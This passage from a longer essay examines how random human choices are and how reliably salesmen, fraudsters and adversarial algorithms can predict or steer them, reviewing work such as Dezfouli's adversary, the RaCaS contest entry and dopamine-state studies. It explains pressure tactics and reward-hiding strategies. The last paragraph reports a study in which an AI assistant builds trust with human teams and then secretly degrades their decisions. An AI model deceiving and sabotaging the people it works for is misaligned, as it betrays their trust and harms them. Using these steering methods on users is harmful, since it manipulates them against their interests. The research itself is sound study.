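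Both experiments changed the prizes on both sides. Multiplying every prize by ten doesn't change how attractive one lottery is relative to the other, at least for someone whose attitude to risk doesn't depend on the size of the prizes. A bribe of £10,000 goes to one side only, so the evidence that reversals fade as the gap grows applies to it directly. There is therefore much better evidence that a manipulator can reduce inconsistency by raising the reward for one answer than by raising the stakes of the whole decision.

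Inconsistency also occurs in high-stakes decisions that shape a career. Applicants to German medical schools have to submit several rankings of the universities at once, although only one will count. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Dwenger and colleagues reported in 2018 that 14% of applicants gave rankings that contradicted each other. Some may have been hedging, as the students in Los Angeles were. People are also inconsistent about choices that aren't gambles. In two more short experiments, Agranov and Ortoleva asked students three times in a row to choose between payments at different dates, or between ways of sharing money with two other people. The students' answers varied in 34% and 42% of cases, respectively.

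### Hurry and distraction

Salesmen and fraudsters often pressure customers by setting deadlines, talking quickly and giving them too much to think about. A customer who gives in may have come to want what is on offer, or she may have become worse at choosing what she wants. Either way there is a sale, but how reliable the method is depends greatly on which of the two happened.

Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne tried to separate these effects in *Taxing cognitive capacities reduces choice consistency rather than preference* (2018). They studied people choosing under mental load, with part of their attention taken up by something else, and used models that estimate a person's preferences separately from the noise in her choices. Load mostly made people less consistent and left their preferences unchanged.

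More noise moves every choice probability towards 50%. Distraction that adds noise will therefore make cautious people take more risks and bold people take fewer, so an experimenter who tests only one of these groups might conclude that distraction makes people bolder, or more cautious. This could help explain why, as Adamo and Coricelli note in their review of earlier work, time pressure and mental load have sometimes increased risk-taking and sometimes reduced it, depending on the task and how the experimenter framed it.

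As with the kettles, the extra noise helps a manipulator with people who would probably refuse him, but it makes people who would probably agree less likely to do so. If pressure doubles the noise in a logit model and has no other effect, a person's chance of agreeing rises from 1% to 9%, or from 10% to 25%. But a 90% chance falls to 75%, and a 99% chance falls to 91%.

A fraudster who telephones thousands of people, nearly all of whom would refuse if they thought about it, therefore has good reason to hurry them. He gets nine times as many victims, and he doesn't care which people say yes. An adviser who has spent a month winning over one rich client should instead give her all the time she wants, because by then noise in her decision can only lose him the sale.

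Deadlines probably have the most effect on people who were already undecided. Students in Los Angeles took a median of ten seconds over a hard pair the first time they saw it, and four seconds over an easy one. A five-second limit would have cut short more than half of the hard decisions and less than half of the easy ones. A customer who thinks an offer is plainly bad can refuse it in a few seconds, so hurrying her helps the salesman very little.

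Real pressure may also change what people want. A caller who claims that the police are on their way makes people's choices noisier, but also frightens them, which can make paying seem more worthwhile. The experiments on mental load excluded threats, so they are a better guide to the effects of haste and distraction. When a fraudster combines a deadline with a frightening story, the deadline adds noise and the story pushes people towards paying. If the story is good enough to persuade most people, the deadline starts to work against him, because the noise then loses him more payments than it gains.

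## Is the variation random, or could a better-informed manipulator predict it?

A logit model doesn't specify what its random term represents. It may be randomness in the shopper herself, in which case even someone who knew everything about her on Monday morning could only give odds for Monday's choice. Or it may represent causes the observer doesn't see, such as how well she slept. McFadden's random term included differences in taste between people, so it could apply even if each of them knew exactly what they wanted.

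If the randomness in a shopper's choices is inherent, the limits implied by the models of choice apply to every salesman, however well he knows her. But if her choices vary because of causes he can't see, he can influence her more reliably as he learns more about them. A company that tracked its customers' sleep, spending and browsing might then be able to steer people who look erratic to everyone else.

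### How much a hidden cause can explain

The formula for Ashby and Barton also applies to one person in different states. Let m be her average choice probability over all occasions, and V the variance of that probability across her states. Her answers on two randomly chosen occasions differ with probability 2m(1 − m). If an observer compares only occasions on which she was in the same state, her answers differ with average probability 2[m(1 − m) − V].

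Suppose a resident of Ashby says yes 90% of the time after a good night's sleep and 50% of the time after a bad one, and sleeps well half the time. On average she says yes 70% of the time. Her answers differ 42% of the time on two random days, but 34% of the time on two days that follow the same kind of sleep. Sleep therefore explains about a fifth of her apparent randomness. If the observer found other causes, V might rise as far as 0.21, at which point her answers on matched days would never differ. But V might also stay well below 0.21, however much he learned.

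Konovalova and Pachur's *Taking Probabilistic Choice Seriously* traces variable choices to how the mind processes information, uncertainty about the environment, and errors in carrying out a choice, which can come from time pressure or boredom. A seller can probably best exploit uncertainty about the environment, because he often knows more about his product than his customers do. He is less likely to know in advance when a customer will choose something by mistake.

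### Mistakes that follow a rule

Some behaviour looks random only because the observer hasn't worked out the rule behind it. In *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) point out that many models attribute variable behaviour to noise in the brain. They propose another major source, suboptimal inference, in which a person combines evidence by a rule that isn't the best one for the task.

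A fixed rule can produce choices that look random when the details of a problem change. Suppose a shopper wants the cheaper of two kettles but always ignores the pence, and takes the one on the left if there is a tie. If the kettles cost £19.95 and £20.45, she compares 19 with 20 and chooses correctly. If they cost £20.20 and £20.70, she sees a tie and buys the dearer one whenever it is on the left. An experimenter who had recorded only that the prices differed by 50p would see her choose correctly on some trials and not others, and might think the variation was random. Someone who knew her rule could predict every choice, and could make her overpay by setting the prices and positions.

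*Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off for decisions with asymmetric evidence* describes a way to measure this effect. People had to judge which jar a set of balls came from, and different sets could favour the same jar equally strongly. The analysis counts variability as noise if it doesn't depend on which balls a person saw, and separately counts systematic differences in choices between equally informative sets. Alexandre Pouget, who worked on the paper with Beck, similarly argued in a recorded talk, VideoLectures' *What limits performance in decision making?* (2015), that suboptimal inference can be mistaken for neural noise when rodents process smells.

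A person can make errors by following the wrong rule or by applying the right rule imprecisely, and *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* recommends testing for these separately. A wrong rule that someone follows precisely is much more useful to a manipulator than imprecision. Once he has found a case in which the rule fails, he can use that case again, as an attacker can reuse an adversarial example.

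A wrong rule can't fully explain the reversals in the experiments with gambles, though. Someone following a fixed rule would give the same answer to the same question, but people in the first Warwick experiment gave different answers in 19.3% of comparisons between identical pairs. Either something about the person changed between the two occasions, or the process that produced the answer was random.

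### Showing people the same evidence twice

Perception researchers separate rules from noise with the double-pass method, in which people judge exactly the same stimuli twice. Errors from a fixed rule will recur on the second pass, while errors from noise will be unrelated across the two passes. Researchers can therefore tell the two apart without knowing what the rule is.

*Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to judgments that combine several pieces of evidence. People saw between 2 and 16 striped patterns, or "cards", at about three a second, then decided which of two or three decks the cards had come from. Each deck favoured stripes at a different angle, but the angles varied so much that any one card was weak evidence. An ideal observer would work out how strongly each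 card favoured each deck and add up the results. People's accuracy rose with the number of cards but stayed well below the ideal.

Noise could have entered when people saw the cards, when they combined the evidence, or when they chose a response. The researchers used the first two experiments to find out which:

- Noise in choosing a response should be the same after 2 cards as after 16. The measured variability instead grew almost in proportion to the number of cards.
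- Noise in seeing the cards could explain the errors only if people needed a difference of about 19 degrees to tell two angles apart reliably. When the researchers tested a new group directly, a difference of 2.4 degrees was enough.
- Noise in combining the evidence fitted best. In the trials with two decks, it accounted for 89% of the variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second.

The third experiment repeated each sequence of cards later without the participants' knowledge. Fixed rules explained 33% of the suboptimality in people's choices with two decks and 37% with three. The other two-thirds was random, and almost all of it arose when people combined the evidence. With two decks, this randomness wasted about 29% of the information in each card.

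The researchers also repeated some sequences with the cards in a different order, or with each angle mirrored around the average for its deck. Neither change would affect an ideal observer, but both made people less consistent. People gave too much weight to the most recent cards and to stripes close to vertical or horizontal. A manipulator could exploit the first habit by putting his best evidence last.

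How well could someone predict these choices if he knew all of a person's habits? The hardest case is one in which the cards favour neither deck, so that her errors alone decide the answer. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, and the observer knows the part that makes up a share s of their variance but nothing about the rest. His best guess is then right with probability

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π

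| Share of the error variance he knows | Accuracy of his best guess |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One third | 70% |
| Two thirds | 80% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 97% |

If a third of the variance comes from fixed habits, as in this experiment, a manipulator who knew those habits perfectly would predict 70% of choices correctly. To reach 97%, he would have to account for nearly everything that differs between occasions. His predictions would be more accurate when the cards clearly favoured one deck, because errors would then seldom change the choice.

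Drugowitsch and colleagues conclude that imprecise inference sets a low upper bound on how predictable people's choices can be. Their method doesn't support so strong a claim, because it counts an error as systematic only if its cause is the same both times a person does the same trial. If someone was anxious the first time and calm the second, the effect of her anxiety is counted as random, even if an observer could have predicted it.

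The researchers checked for such changes. The division between fixed and random errors was about the same in both halves of the experiment, and for repeats that were close together and far apart, so slow changes such as growing fatigue are unlikely to explain much. They also estimated lapses of attention separately. But these checks would all miss a fluctuation that lasted only a few seconds. Their bound therefore applies to an observer who knows the evidence and the person's habits but can't see the person's current state.

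Drugowitsch's group has also found cases where apparent noise has a systematic cause. With Pouget's laboratory and one other, it studied how suboptimal assumptions, rather than noise in neurons, can make behaviour variable (Drugowitsch Lab, 2020). How much of the variation is random may depend a good deal on the task.

### Noise in learning and in value

The card experiments had correct answers, and the evidence was on the screen. A shopper often relies instead on what she has learned from earlier purchases, and that learning may be noisy too. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which people chose repeatedly between options whose rewards changed gradually. In the model that best matched their behaviour, the learning itself was noisy, so each time a person saw a reward, she adjusted her estimate of that option by slightly the wrong amount.

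An error in learning lasts longer than a slip in carrying out a choice. A shopper who comes away from a good kettle with too low an opinion of it may avoid the brand for years. Nobody could have predicted the original error, but the low opinion it left her with still influences what she buys. A company that has a record of her turning the brand down last time can therefore predict that she will probably do so again.

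Learning noise doesn't always rise and fall with other kinds of variability. In one of the three conditions in *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, people's choices were more variable than in the other two, but their learning was more precise. A customer who keeps trying different brands may therefore have a fairly accurate idea of each one.

Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019), in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, looked for noise in the brain's calculation of value. They scanned 33 people while each made 108 choices. In each choice, the person divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that both were equally likely to be chosen. Nobody was perfectly consistent, but the median person's choices contained only 59 contradictions, compared with about 4,570 for simulated people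 who chose at random.

To measure how inconsistent each choice was, the researchers removed the choices one at a time and recalculated the person's overall inconsistency score. The more the score fell, the more inconsistent the removed choice had been. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex rose with this measure, and also with the value of the option the person chose. Activity in the visual cortex, which the researchers used as a comparison, showed no link with inconsistency. They propose that neural activity naturally fluctuates, which makes the brain's estimates of value fluctuate too, and that the largest fluctuations produce the most inconsistent choices.

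The overlap between value and inconsistency fits this proposal, but it also fits others. The anterior cingulate responds to how difficult a choice is, and people may be more inconsistent when choices are hard. The inconsistency score also depends on a mathematical function fitted to each person's preferences. As with the noise estimates that Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi examined, a person who strictly followed a rule that the function couldn't describe might look inconsistent. And because the budgets varied at random, the experiment included no double-pass test of whether people would repeat their odd choices. The experiment is better evidence about where inconsistency shows up in the brain than about whether it is random.

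### What the last few minutes reveal

Watching a person helps a manipulator predict her next random deviation only if her deviations are correlated over time. Sanborn and colleagues argue that they often are. In their account, the brain deals with uncertainty by sampling possible answers one at a time, and each sample tends to be close to the one before. A homeowner whose estimate of the flood risk is unusually high now will probably still have a high estimate a minute later. An insurance salesman who hears this estimate learns something about what she will do next, although he couldn't have predicted the estimate itself.

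They also report that very large deviations are more common than in a normal distribution. If this is true of noise in choices as well as in estimates, the salesman's last few percentage points of reliability could be hard to gain, as they were with Cauchy noise.

Recent events also affect people's predictions. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* models people as predicting from a running count of the patterns they have seen, in which older patterns gradually lose weight. In the card experiments, people leaned slightly towards whichever deck had just been correct, but not towards their own previous answer. The lean towards the last correct deck made up only 7% of the systematic error with two decks and 1% with three, so someone who controlled what people saw on the previous trial would have gained very little.

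Slow changes in people's preferences also leave much of the inconsistency unexplained. Sanborn and colleagues cite an analysis of repeated gambles that allowed for people's gradual move towards safer options. More than 14% of repeated answers were still inconsistent.

### Waiting for the right brain state

*Endogenous fluctuations in the dopaminergic midbrain drive behavioral choice variability* (Chew, Hauser and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that detected a hidden cause of variation in people's choices before they chose. The researchers measured activity in a part of the midbrain that contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons. This activity rises and falls even when nothing is happening. A computer monitored it in real time and offered the person a choice only when it was unusually low or high. The choice was between a guaranteed sum of money and a 50% chance of £6, £9 or £12.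 The researchers had set the guaranteed sums close to the amount at which each person found the two options equally attractive, and they used the same set of choices for both brain states.

The 43 participants took the gamble 59.6% of the time when brain activity was low and 56.2% of the time when it was high. Thirty of them gambled more when activity was low, and the difference didn't depend on how attractive the gamble was. People seemed slightly more willing to gamble in general at those times, without valuing the options differently. So a brain scan can reveal a cause of people's choices that an ordinary observer would have to treat as noise.

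The effect is small, however. If we treat the two averages as one person's probabilities, V is 0.017², or about 0.0003. Her answers would differ 48.8% of the time on two random occasions, and 48.7% of the time on two occasions with the same midbrain activity. The scanner would not help an observer predict her choices, because his best guess would be "gamble" in both states. Someone who wanted her to gamble would have a steering rate of 59.6% if he waited for low activity, compared with 57.9% if he made the offer in either state at random.

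Chew and colleagues expect that electrodes would reveal a larger effect, because brain scans are an indirect and noisy measure of neural activity. They also say it would be surprising if the state of the brain at the moment of the offer had a large effect, given how many other things influence a risky decision. For comparison, they cite a study in which a standard dose of levodopa, a drug that the brain turns into dopamine, increased risk-taking by only 5% on average. Many small causes could still add up to most of the apparent noise, but a manipulator would have to measure a great many of them and would not have time to do so before the person chose.

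### Stable leanings between identical options

A manipulator can learn a person's habits much more easily than their passing brain states, and some habits exist where we might expect pure chance. Lebovich's *Rooted in Choice* describes experiments in which people chose between two options with no reason to prefer either. Individuals consistently favoured one option, but different people favoured different ones, so the choices might look random when averaged over a group.

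Lebovich and colleagues suggested in 2019 that these biases come from random differences in wiring. They built computer models of the networks of neurons that make decisions, using the same statistical rules each time. Chance differences in the details of the networks were enough to make each one favour a particular side. In this account, the randomness occurs once, when the network forms, and the resulting preference is fixed.

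A person might also have learned such a bias from past rewards, so the follow-up tested how long the biases last and whether feedback could change them. People did the same perceptual task twice, 8 or 22 months apart, and their biases in the two sessions were strongly correlated. In another study, the researchers used feedback to nudge people towards one of the options. The effect was still there a day later but had halved after a month, and they estimate it would fall to 1% of its original size by five months. People's old biases came back as the effect faded.

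Lebovich concludes that anyone who wants to know how a person will decide may do better to measure her existing bias than to try to change it. If a customer tends to take whichever of two similar products is on the right, a manipulator can put his own product there. The study doesn't help him with a customer who has a good reason to prefer the other product, because it covers only choices in which people had no reason to care.

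### How close do predictions come to the noise ceiling?

The biases that Lebovich describes show why a choice can have more than one noise ceiling. Suppose half of a shop's customers take the left-hand kettle on 80% of visits, and the other half do the same with the right-hand one. Someone who knows only what is on the shelf can predict at most 50% of the choices, while someone who also knows each customer's habit can predict 80%. Knowing what is different about today's visit may improve the prediction further. The ceilings calculated from people's repeated answers to gambles account for each person's habits but not for what is different about each occasion.

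A ceiling makes it possible to judge how good a prediction is. Economists call the following fraction the completeness of a model:

completeness = (model's accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (noise ceiling − baseline accuracy)

The baseline is the accuracy of a simple rule, such as guessing at random. A completeness of 100% means the model predicts as well as anyone could with the same information, even if it is often wrong.

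The better of Kovalenko and colleagues' two models was right 74% of the time, and the ceiling for their data could be as high as 82%. With an 82% ceiling, the model achieves 24 of the 32 percentage points of possible improvement over a coin toss, so its completeness is 75%. Assuming that everyone will repeat their earlier answer is right 71% of the time, and measured against that baseline the model achieves only 3 of 11 points, or 27%. If the true ceiling is only 74%, the model is already complete by either standard. With just two answers to each question, the data can't establish the true ceiling, so a manipulator can't tell whether a better model would be worth building.

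Machine learning can find patterns that theories of choice leave out. In *Using deep learning to predict human decisions*, Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz (2022) used data from 965 people who played an online game with four doors. Each door gave a reward between 1 and 98 that drifted over 150 rounds. The researchers trained a neural network to predict a player's next choice from her last four choices and their rewards, then tested it on people whose data it hadn't seen.

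| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25% |
| Standard model of learning from rewards | 68.2% |
| Neural network without the rewards | 69.9% |
| Neural network with the rewards | 72.3% |

The network that was given no information about the rewards predicted choices slightly better than the standard theory of how people learn from them. Much of the players' predictability therefore came from habit, such as choosing the same door again or trying the doors in a particular pattern. The players had no money at stake, which may have made habits more common. But a company could easily collect this kind of information, since four clicks were enough to predict a stranger's fifth about 70% of the time.

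Nobody knows how much of the remaining 27.7% was noise. The rewards kept drifting, so players rarely if ever faced exactly the same situation twice, and without repeats we can't calculate the highest accuracy any predictor could reach. But Fintz and colleagues found that the network's accuracy rose somewhat when it could use more than four past choices, so at least a few of its errors came from missing information.

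All the models were accurate when one door was clearly better than the others, and much less accurate when the rewards were close. This is a problem for a manipulator who relies on small pushes, because people are easiest to push when they are nearly indifferent, which is also when he is least able to predict what they would have done without him.

### Why predicting a choice is different from controlling it

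Information can help a manipulator even when it doesn't improve his predictions. The resident of Ashby says yes 90% of the time after a good night's sleep and 50% of the time after a bad one. If good and bad nights are equally common, a salesman who knows nothing about her sleep can always guess yes and be right 70% of the time. Learning how she slept doesn't raise that average, because he still can't do better than 50% after a bad night. But if he can also choose when to visit, he can go only after good nights, which raises his steering rate to 90%.

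Better information can improve a manipulator's predictions without making him more successful. Suppose a tenant never buys anything in the week her rent is due. Her landlord knows when that is, so he could predict her refusals perfectly, but this won't help him if he has to sell her something that week.

Predicting a person's mood helps a manipulator only if acting on the prediction works more often than using the same approach every time. A salesman who always talks about price will succeed 60% of the time with the shopper who wants a bargain on 60% of days and the finest kettle on the rest. If he can read her mood with 80% accuracy on both kinds of day, and acts on his reading, he will succeed 80% of the time. If his accuracy is only 55%, he should keep talking about price, because his reading helps him only when it is right more than 60% of the time.

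A strong push can make prediction unnecessary, and an unpredictable person can be easier to control than a predictable one. In a model with logistic noise, a shopper who is exactly indifferent is as unpredictable as possible, yet a push of 4.6 gets her to choose the expensive kettle 99% of the time. A shopper who dislikes the kettle enough to refuse it 99.75% of the time is almost perfectly predictable, but getting her to choose it 99% of the time takes a push of 10.6.

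Good predictions can also mislead a manipulator about the effects of intervening. Shoppers who spend ten minutes looking at a kettle probably buy it more often than those who glance at it, so a model could use viewing time to predict sales. But keeping people in the shop longer might not sell more kettles, because those who stay may do so because they already want to buy. To know what an intervention does, a manipulator has to try it and compare the results with what happens without it, or have some other good reason to believe that one thing causes the other.

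Biswas, Gupta and Mukherjee (2026), in *You Are in Control of Your State*, accept this distinction but are optimistic about control. They argue that variation within a person reflects her changing biological and mental state rather than noise, so anyone who wants to change an outcome should change that state while she is forming a decision. Their evidence is thin, because they describe general patterns among more than 200,000 users of a behavioural platform but report no measurements that test the theory and don't claim that any particular intervention works. The size of the midbrain effect that Chew and colleagues found is a reason to doubt their optimism, at least for the states that researchers can measure today.

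People can also make themselves harder to predict. Konovalova and Pachur note that some prey animals move erratically to avoid capture, and that acting unpredictably is the best strategy in some competitive games. A customer has a similar reason to be erratic if a seller raises the price whenever he expects her to buy. This motive differs from wanting to spread her bets between two lotteries. Being erratic protects her against a seller who has to guess what she will do, but it is of little use against one who can make an offer she would accept in any mood.

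## How reliably have experiments steered people's choices?

A few research teams have built programs to steer people towards an option picked in advance, and counted how often people chose it. In a simple task with two options, the best programs got people to choose that option about 70% of the time. People's inconsistency may be one reason the programs did no better, but the rules of the task also made steering difficult.

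### Practising on an imitation

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020), people chose 100 times between a square on the left of a screen and one on the right. After each choice, a smiley or sad face showed whether they had won a cent. Before each choice, a program set whether each square would pay. The program was designed to get people to choose one of the squares, the target, as often as possible, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session.

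A program that learned by trial and error on real people would need far too many of them, so the researchers trained it on an imitation instead:

1. They trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, to predict the choices of 484 people who had done the task with nobody adapting the rewards to steer them. The trained network was their imitation of a human player.
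2. They froze the imitation and trained a second program, the adversary, to steer it. The adversary scored a point whenever the imitation chose the target, and it gradually found ways of assigning the rewards that scored more points.
3. They tried the adversary on 157 new people. The imitation no longer made any choices, but it kept track of each person's choices and passed its running summary to the adversary, which used it to assign the next rewards.

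People chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% we'd expect from equal rewards. The imitation had chosen it 76.4% of the time. The researchers also trained an adversary against a Q-learner, a standard simulated learner that estimates the reward from each option and usually picks the one with the higher estimate. The Q-learner chose the target 73.4% of the time.

The adversary's main tactic was to hide rewards. People saw only the result for the square they picked, so they missed any reward on the other one. The adversary began by rewarding the target several times in a row, then rewarded it just often enough to keep people choosing it. It used up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to pick that square. In one simulation, the imitation tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, so the adversary put a reward on the other square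 right after each such try.

### Causing mistakes and building trust

Dezfouli and colleagues also tried to make people commit errors. In their go/no-go task, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and do nothing when they saw a rare one. Each person saw 350 shapes, of which 10% were rare. For 139 people, an adversary chose the order of the shapes without any information about their responses. They made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order.

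The error rate rose from 2.7% of responses to 3.3%, a small but statistically reliable increase. Even if every error had been on one of the 35 rare shapes, the error rate on those would have risen only from 27% to 33%, so a manipulator who needed a mistake at a particular moment would usually have failed. The researchers excluded people who made 32 or more errors, some of whom may have been the easiest to push into mistakes.

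In the third experiment, people played ten rounds of an investment game, with an adversary as their trustee. In each round, the person received 20 units and sent any part of them to the trustee. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the trustee could return some of it. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Another, trained to even out the two players' earnings, left a smaller gap between them than random repayment did. Both did slightly worse with people than with the imitation. The game had no single target choice, so it doesn't give a steering rate. It does show that the same method can steer people towards either a fair or an unfair outcome.

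### The Choice Engineering Competition

The task with two squares came from a contest announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). The contest was meant to find out whether mathematical models steer people better than psychological rules of thumb do. Researchers could enter either a fixed schedule, which assigned every reward in advance, or a program that adapted to each person's choices. The organisers planned to judge the two kinds separately. They eventually tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited online, each of whom faced only one entry.

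*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the most successful entry, an adaptive program called RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"). One of its designers writes in *Behind RaCaS* that the idea came from colleagues who tried earlier schedules and kept saying they had worked out the logic.

RaCaS rewards clicks on the target in a pattern that people can discover. At first it rewards every second click, then every third, and later every fourth and fifth. If someone tries the other square, the pattern stops until they commit to the target again. RaCaS places most of the other square's rewards on trials when the target is also due to give one, because people who expect a reward from the target are unlikely to leave it. It places any remaining rewards at the end of the session.

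The 262 people who faced RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time. They won about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have won by clicking at random. People who divided their choices fairly evenly between the squares won 28, and the rest won 24.6.

### How two sides could both win

Two papers published in 2025 seem to disagree about whether mathematical models or intuition worked better for shaping people's choices. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, conclude that mathematical models were the most successful method. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that RaCaS, an entry that came from intuition, beat all the others.

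Both can be right if the organisers' conclusion is about the fixed schedules. RaCaS was in the adaptive part of the contest, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues mention an earlier version of the organisers' results that covered only the fixed part. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) names the winning model as CATIE, which combines several habits, including following trends, repeating earlier choices and exploring. The two versions of RaCaS beat the best fixed schedule by about 5.5 and 4.5 percentage points, which puts the best fixed schedule, and so presumably the CATIE one, at about 65%.

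Intuition also did well among the fixed schedules. *Behind RaCaS* reports that the team's best fixed schedule reached roughly 64%, which wasn't significantly different from the winner. Hebrew University reports that the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed the intuition-based schedules. That may be true of them as a group, but apparently not of the best one.

Adapting to each person seems to have mattered more than where the idea came from. Dezfouli and colleagues built an adversary that was also adaptive but relied on a model of people. They tested it outside the competition, on the same task and online platform, and it did as well as RaCaS. Samples of this size could have missed a real difference of three points in either direction.

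| Who or what chose | How the rewards were assigned | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | Adaptive, trained on the imitation | 76.4% |
| Simulated Q-learner | Adaptive, trained for Q-learning | 73.4% |
| 157 people | Adaptive, trained on the imitation | 70% |
| 262 people | Adaptive, RaCaS | 69.8% |
| People in the competition | Best fixed schedule | about 65% |

The averages for adaptive programs cover the whole session, including the first choices, which the programs had little chance to influence. With RaCaS, the rate rose through most of the session, so it must have been above 70% for part of that time.

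### What the equal-reward rule costs

Some of the missing 30% comes from the rule that both squares must get 25 rewards, so not all of it can be attributed to human inconsistency. Dan and Loewenstein point out that without that rule, the obvious strategy is to reward every choice of the target and never reward the other option.

A program that has to follow the rule may fall well short of 100% even with a perfectly consistent person. The shortfall depends on how that person learns. Suppose two players, Anna and Beth, never act at random, and the program knows their habits exactly.

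Anna tries each square once and from then on picks the one with the better average. The program rewards her first try at the target but not her try at the other square. The target's average then stays above zero however many unrewarded tries follow, so she never goes back to find the other square's 25 rewards. She chooses the target on 99 of the 100 trials.

Beth stays with a square after a reward and switches after a disappointment. Each of the target's 25 rewards keeps her on it for one more trial, but on the other 75 trials she alternates between the squares. The program can therefore get her to choose the target at most 25 + 75/2, or about 63, times.

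Real people chose the target more often than Beth would, so a steering rate of 70% alone isn't evidence that people are random. We would need to know whether people's habits were more like Anna's or Beth's before we could tell how much their randomness mattered.

The rule also makes randomness more of a problem for the program, because hiding a reward depends on knowing when a person won't look. If she has a 20% chance of picking the other square on each of the 25 trials when it holds a reward, she will find about five of those rewards, and each one gives her a reason to return. With RaCaS, people found about 25 rewards altogether, roughly three-quarters of them on the target, so they must have found six or seven on the other square.

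The rule and randomness together kept the Q-learner from choosing the target more often. If both its estimates started at zero and it always picked the option with the higher one, a single reward would keep it on the target, as with Anna. It chose the target only 73.4% of the time because it sometimes picks the option with the lower estimate, so nearly all of the shortfall would disappear if its choices weren't random. The shortfall would also shrink without the rule, because the program could keep rewarding the target and widen the gap between the estimates. The shortfall therefore can't be split into separate amounts for the rule and randomness that add up to the total.

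Sellers don't have to follow such a rule. A shop can discount the expensive kettle without offering the same discount on the cheap one, so we can't use the 70% figure to estimate the most a seller could achieve. But a seller's budget is limited in other ways, and sellers usually can't make a rival's discounts appear only when customers aren't looking.

### Were some people impossible to steer?

The spread of individual results suggests that the 70% steering rate did not come from programs controlling some people completely and others not at all, which was the pattern in Barton. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues give an effect size of 1.16 for RaCaS, which means that the average was 1.16 standard deviations above 50%. The standard deviation of people's steering rates was therefore about 17 percentage points.

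If everybody had the same 69.8% chance of choosing the target on every trial, and each choice were independent, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. If 69.8% of people always chose the target and the rest never did, the standard deviation would be 46 points. Sessions actually differed much more than independent luck allows, but far less than in Barton's all-or-nothing pattern. If the rates followed a bell curve, about one person in eight chose the target less than half the time. These people would account for only about a quarter of RaCaS's failures, and the rest would come from people who chose the target most of the time.

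Even this spread may not reflect lasting differences between people. RaCaS worked partly through a loop in which people who chose the target more often found fewer of the other square's rewards, and so chose the target even more. One lucky find on the other square early on could weaken the loop. Two people with identical habits could therefore differ widely in how often they chose the target, and the same person's choices might differ as much from one day to another.

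In *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 workshop paper, George, Iyer and colleagues argue that a person's susceptibility to steering can be predicted before anyone tries to steer her. They studied the two-option task and the go/no-go task with four-unit neural networks, which are small enough to map how a preference moves after each outcome. They looked for where the preference would settle if the same outcome kept occurring. With no rewards, it settled at −0.24 in ordinary play and at +1.11 under an adversary. If these are the log-odds of choosing one particular option, the chance of choosing it rose from 44% to 75%. Steering had apparently changed people's lasting preference, so that they kept choosing an option even when it wasn't rewarded.

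George and colleagues class 36% of people as resistant. If 36% of the people in the experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues had chosen the target only half the time, the others would have had to choose it about 81% of the time to bring the average to 70%. The standard deviation would then be about 16 points, close to the figure for RaCaS. This similarity doesn't show that resistant people form a separate group, because the standard deviation could be the same if people varied gradually in how easy they were to steer.

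The correlation between people's baseline and their susceptibility was −0.60, which leaves almost two-thirds of the variation in susceptibility unexplained. Part of the correlation may also be an artefact. Susceptibility fell by 0.86 units for each unit increase in baseline. If susceptibility means the shift from the baseline, it would fall by one full unit if people's final preferences were unrelated to their starting ones. Errors in measuring the baseline would also produce a negative correlation, because underestimating the baseline makes the shift look too large.

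The resistant people were close to indifferent at baseline, which is surprising, because in a logit model a push changes the choices of indifferent people most. Some of them may have been clicking without regard to the rewards, in which case they would look indifferent and no schedule of rewards could steer them. Their inconsistency would then have protected them, but mainly because a cent gave them little reason to pay attention. A manipulator with a better offer might have steered them.

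### How much did errors in the imitation cost?

The adversary built by Dezfouli and colleagues did 6.4 points worse with people than with the model trained to imitate human play. They suggest that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from those who faced the adversary. They also warn that an adversary can push play into situations that were rare in the training data, where the model is likely to predict people's choices poorly. Their selection method may also have widened the gap. They compared 18 combinations of training settings and kept the adversary that did best against the model, which would favour one that exploited quirks real people don't have.

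The imitation overstated the adversary's success by 6.4 points, but that gap doesn't measure how much better an adversary would do if it trained on a perfect imitation. It might find tactics that worked much better on people, or 70% might already be close to the best possible.

Using the wrong model of a learner can make steering much less effective. The adversary trained for Q-learning got the imitation of people to choose the target only 58.1% of the time, and the one trained on the imitation got a Q-learner to choose it only 55.2% of the time. In simulations by Dan and Loewenstein, a Q-learner chose the target 70% of the time with an adaptive program designed for Q-learning, but 52% with one designed for CATIE. When the organisers tried fixed schedules on people, the CATIE schedule did best, which suggests that people learn more like CATIE than like a Q-learner.

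*Learning to Lie* (2025) found a similar advantage for a better model of people in a different setting. An AI assistant worked with 25 human teams for ten rounds without attacking them, then tried to damage their decisions for 15 rounds. It used a machine-learning model with 13 teams and a psychological model with the other 12. In both groups, scores fell below the level projected from the opening rounds, but the fall was statistically reliable only with the machine-learning model. With so few teams, the size of the advantage is uncertain.

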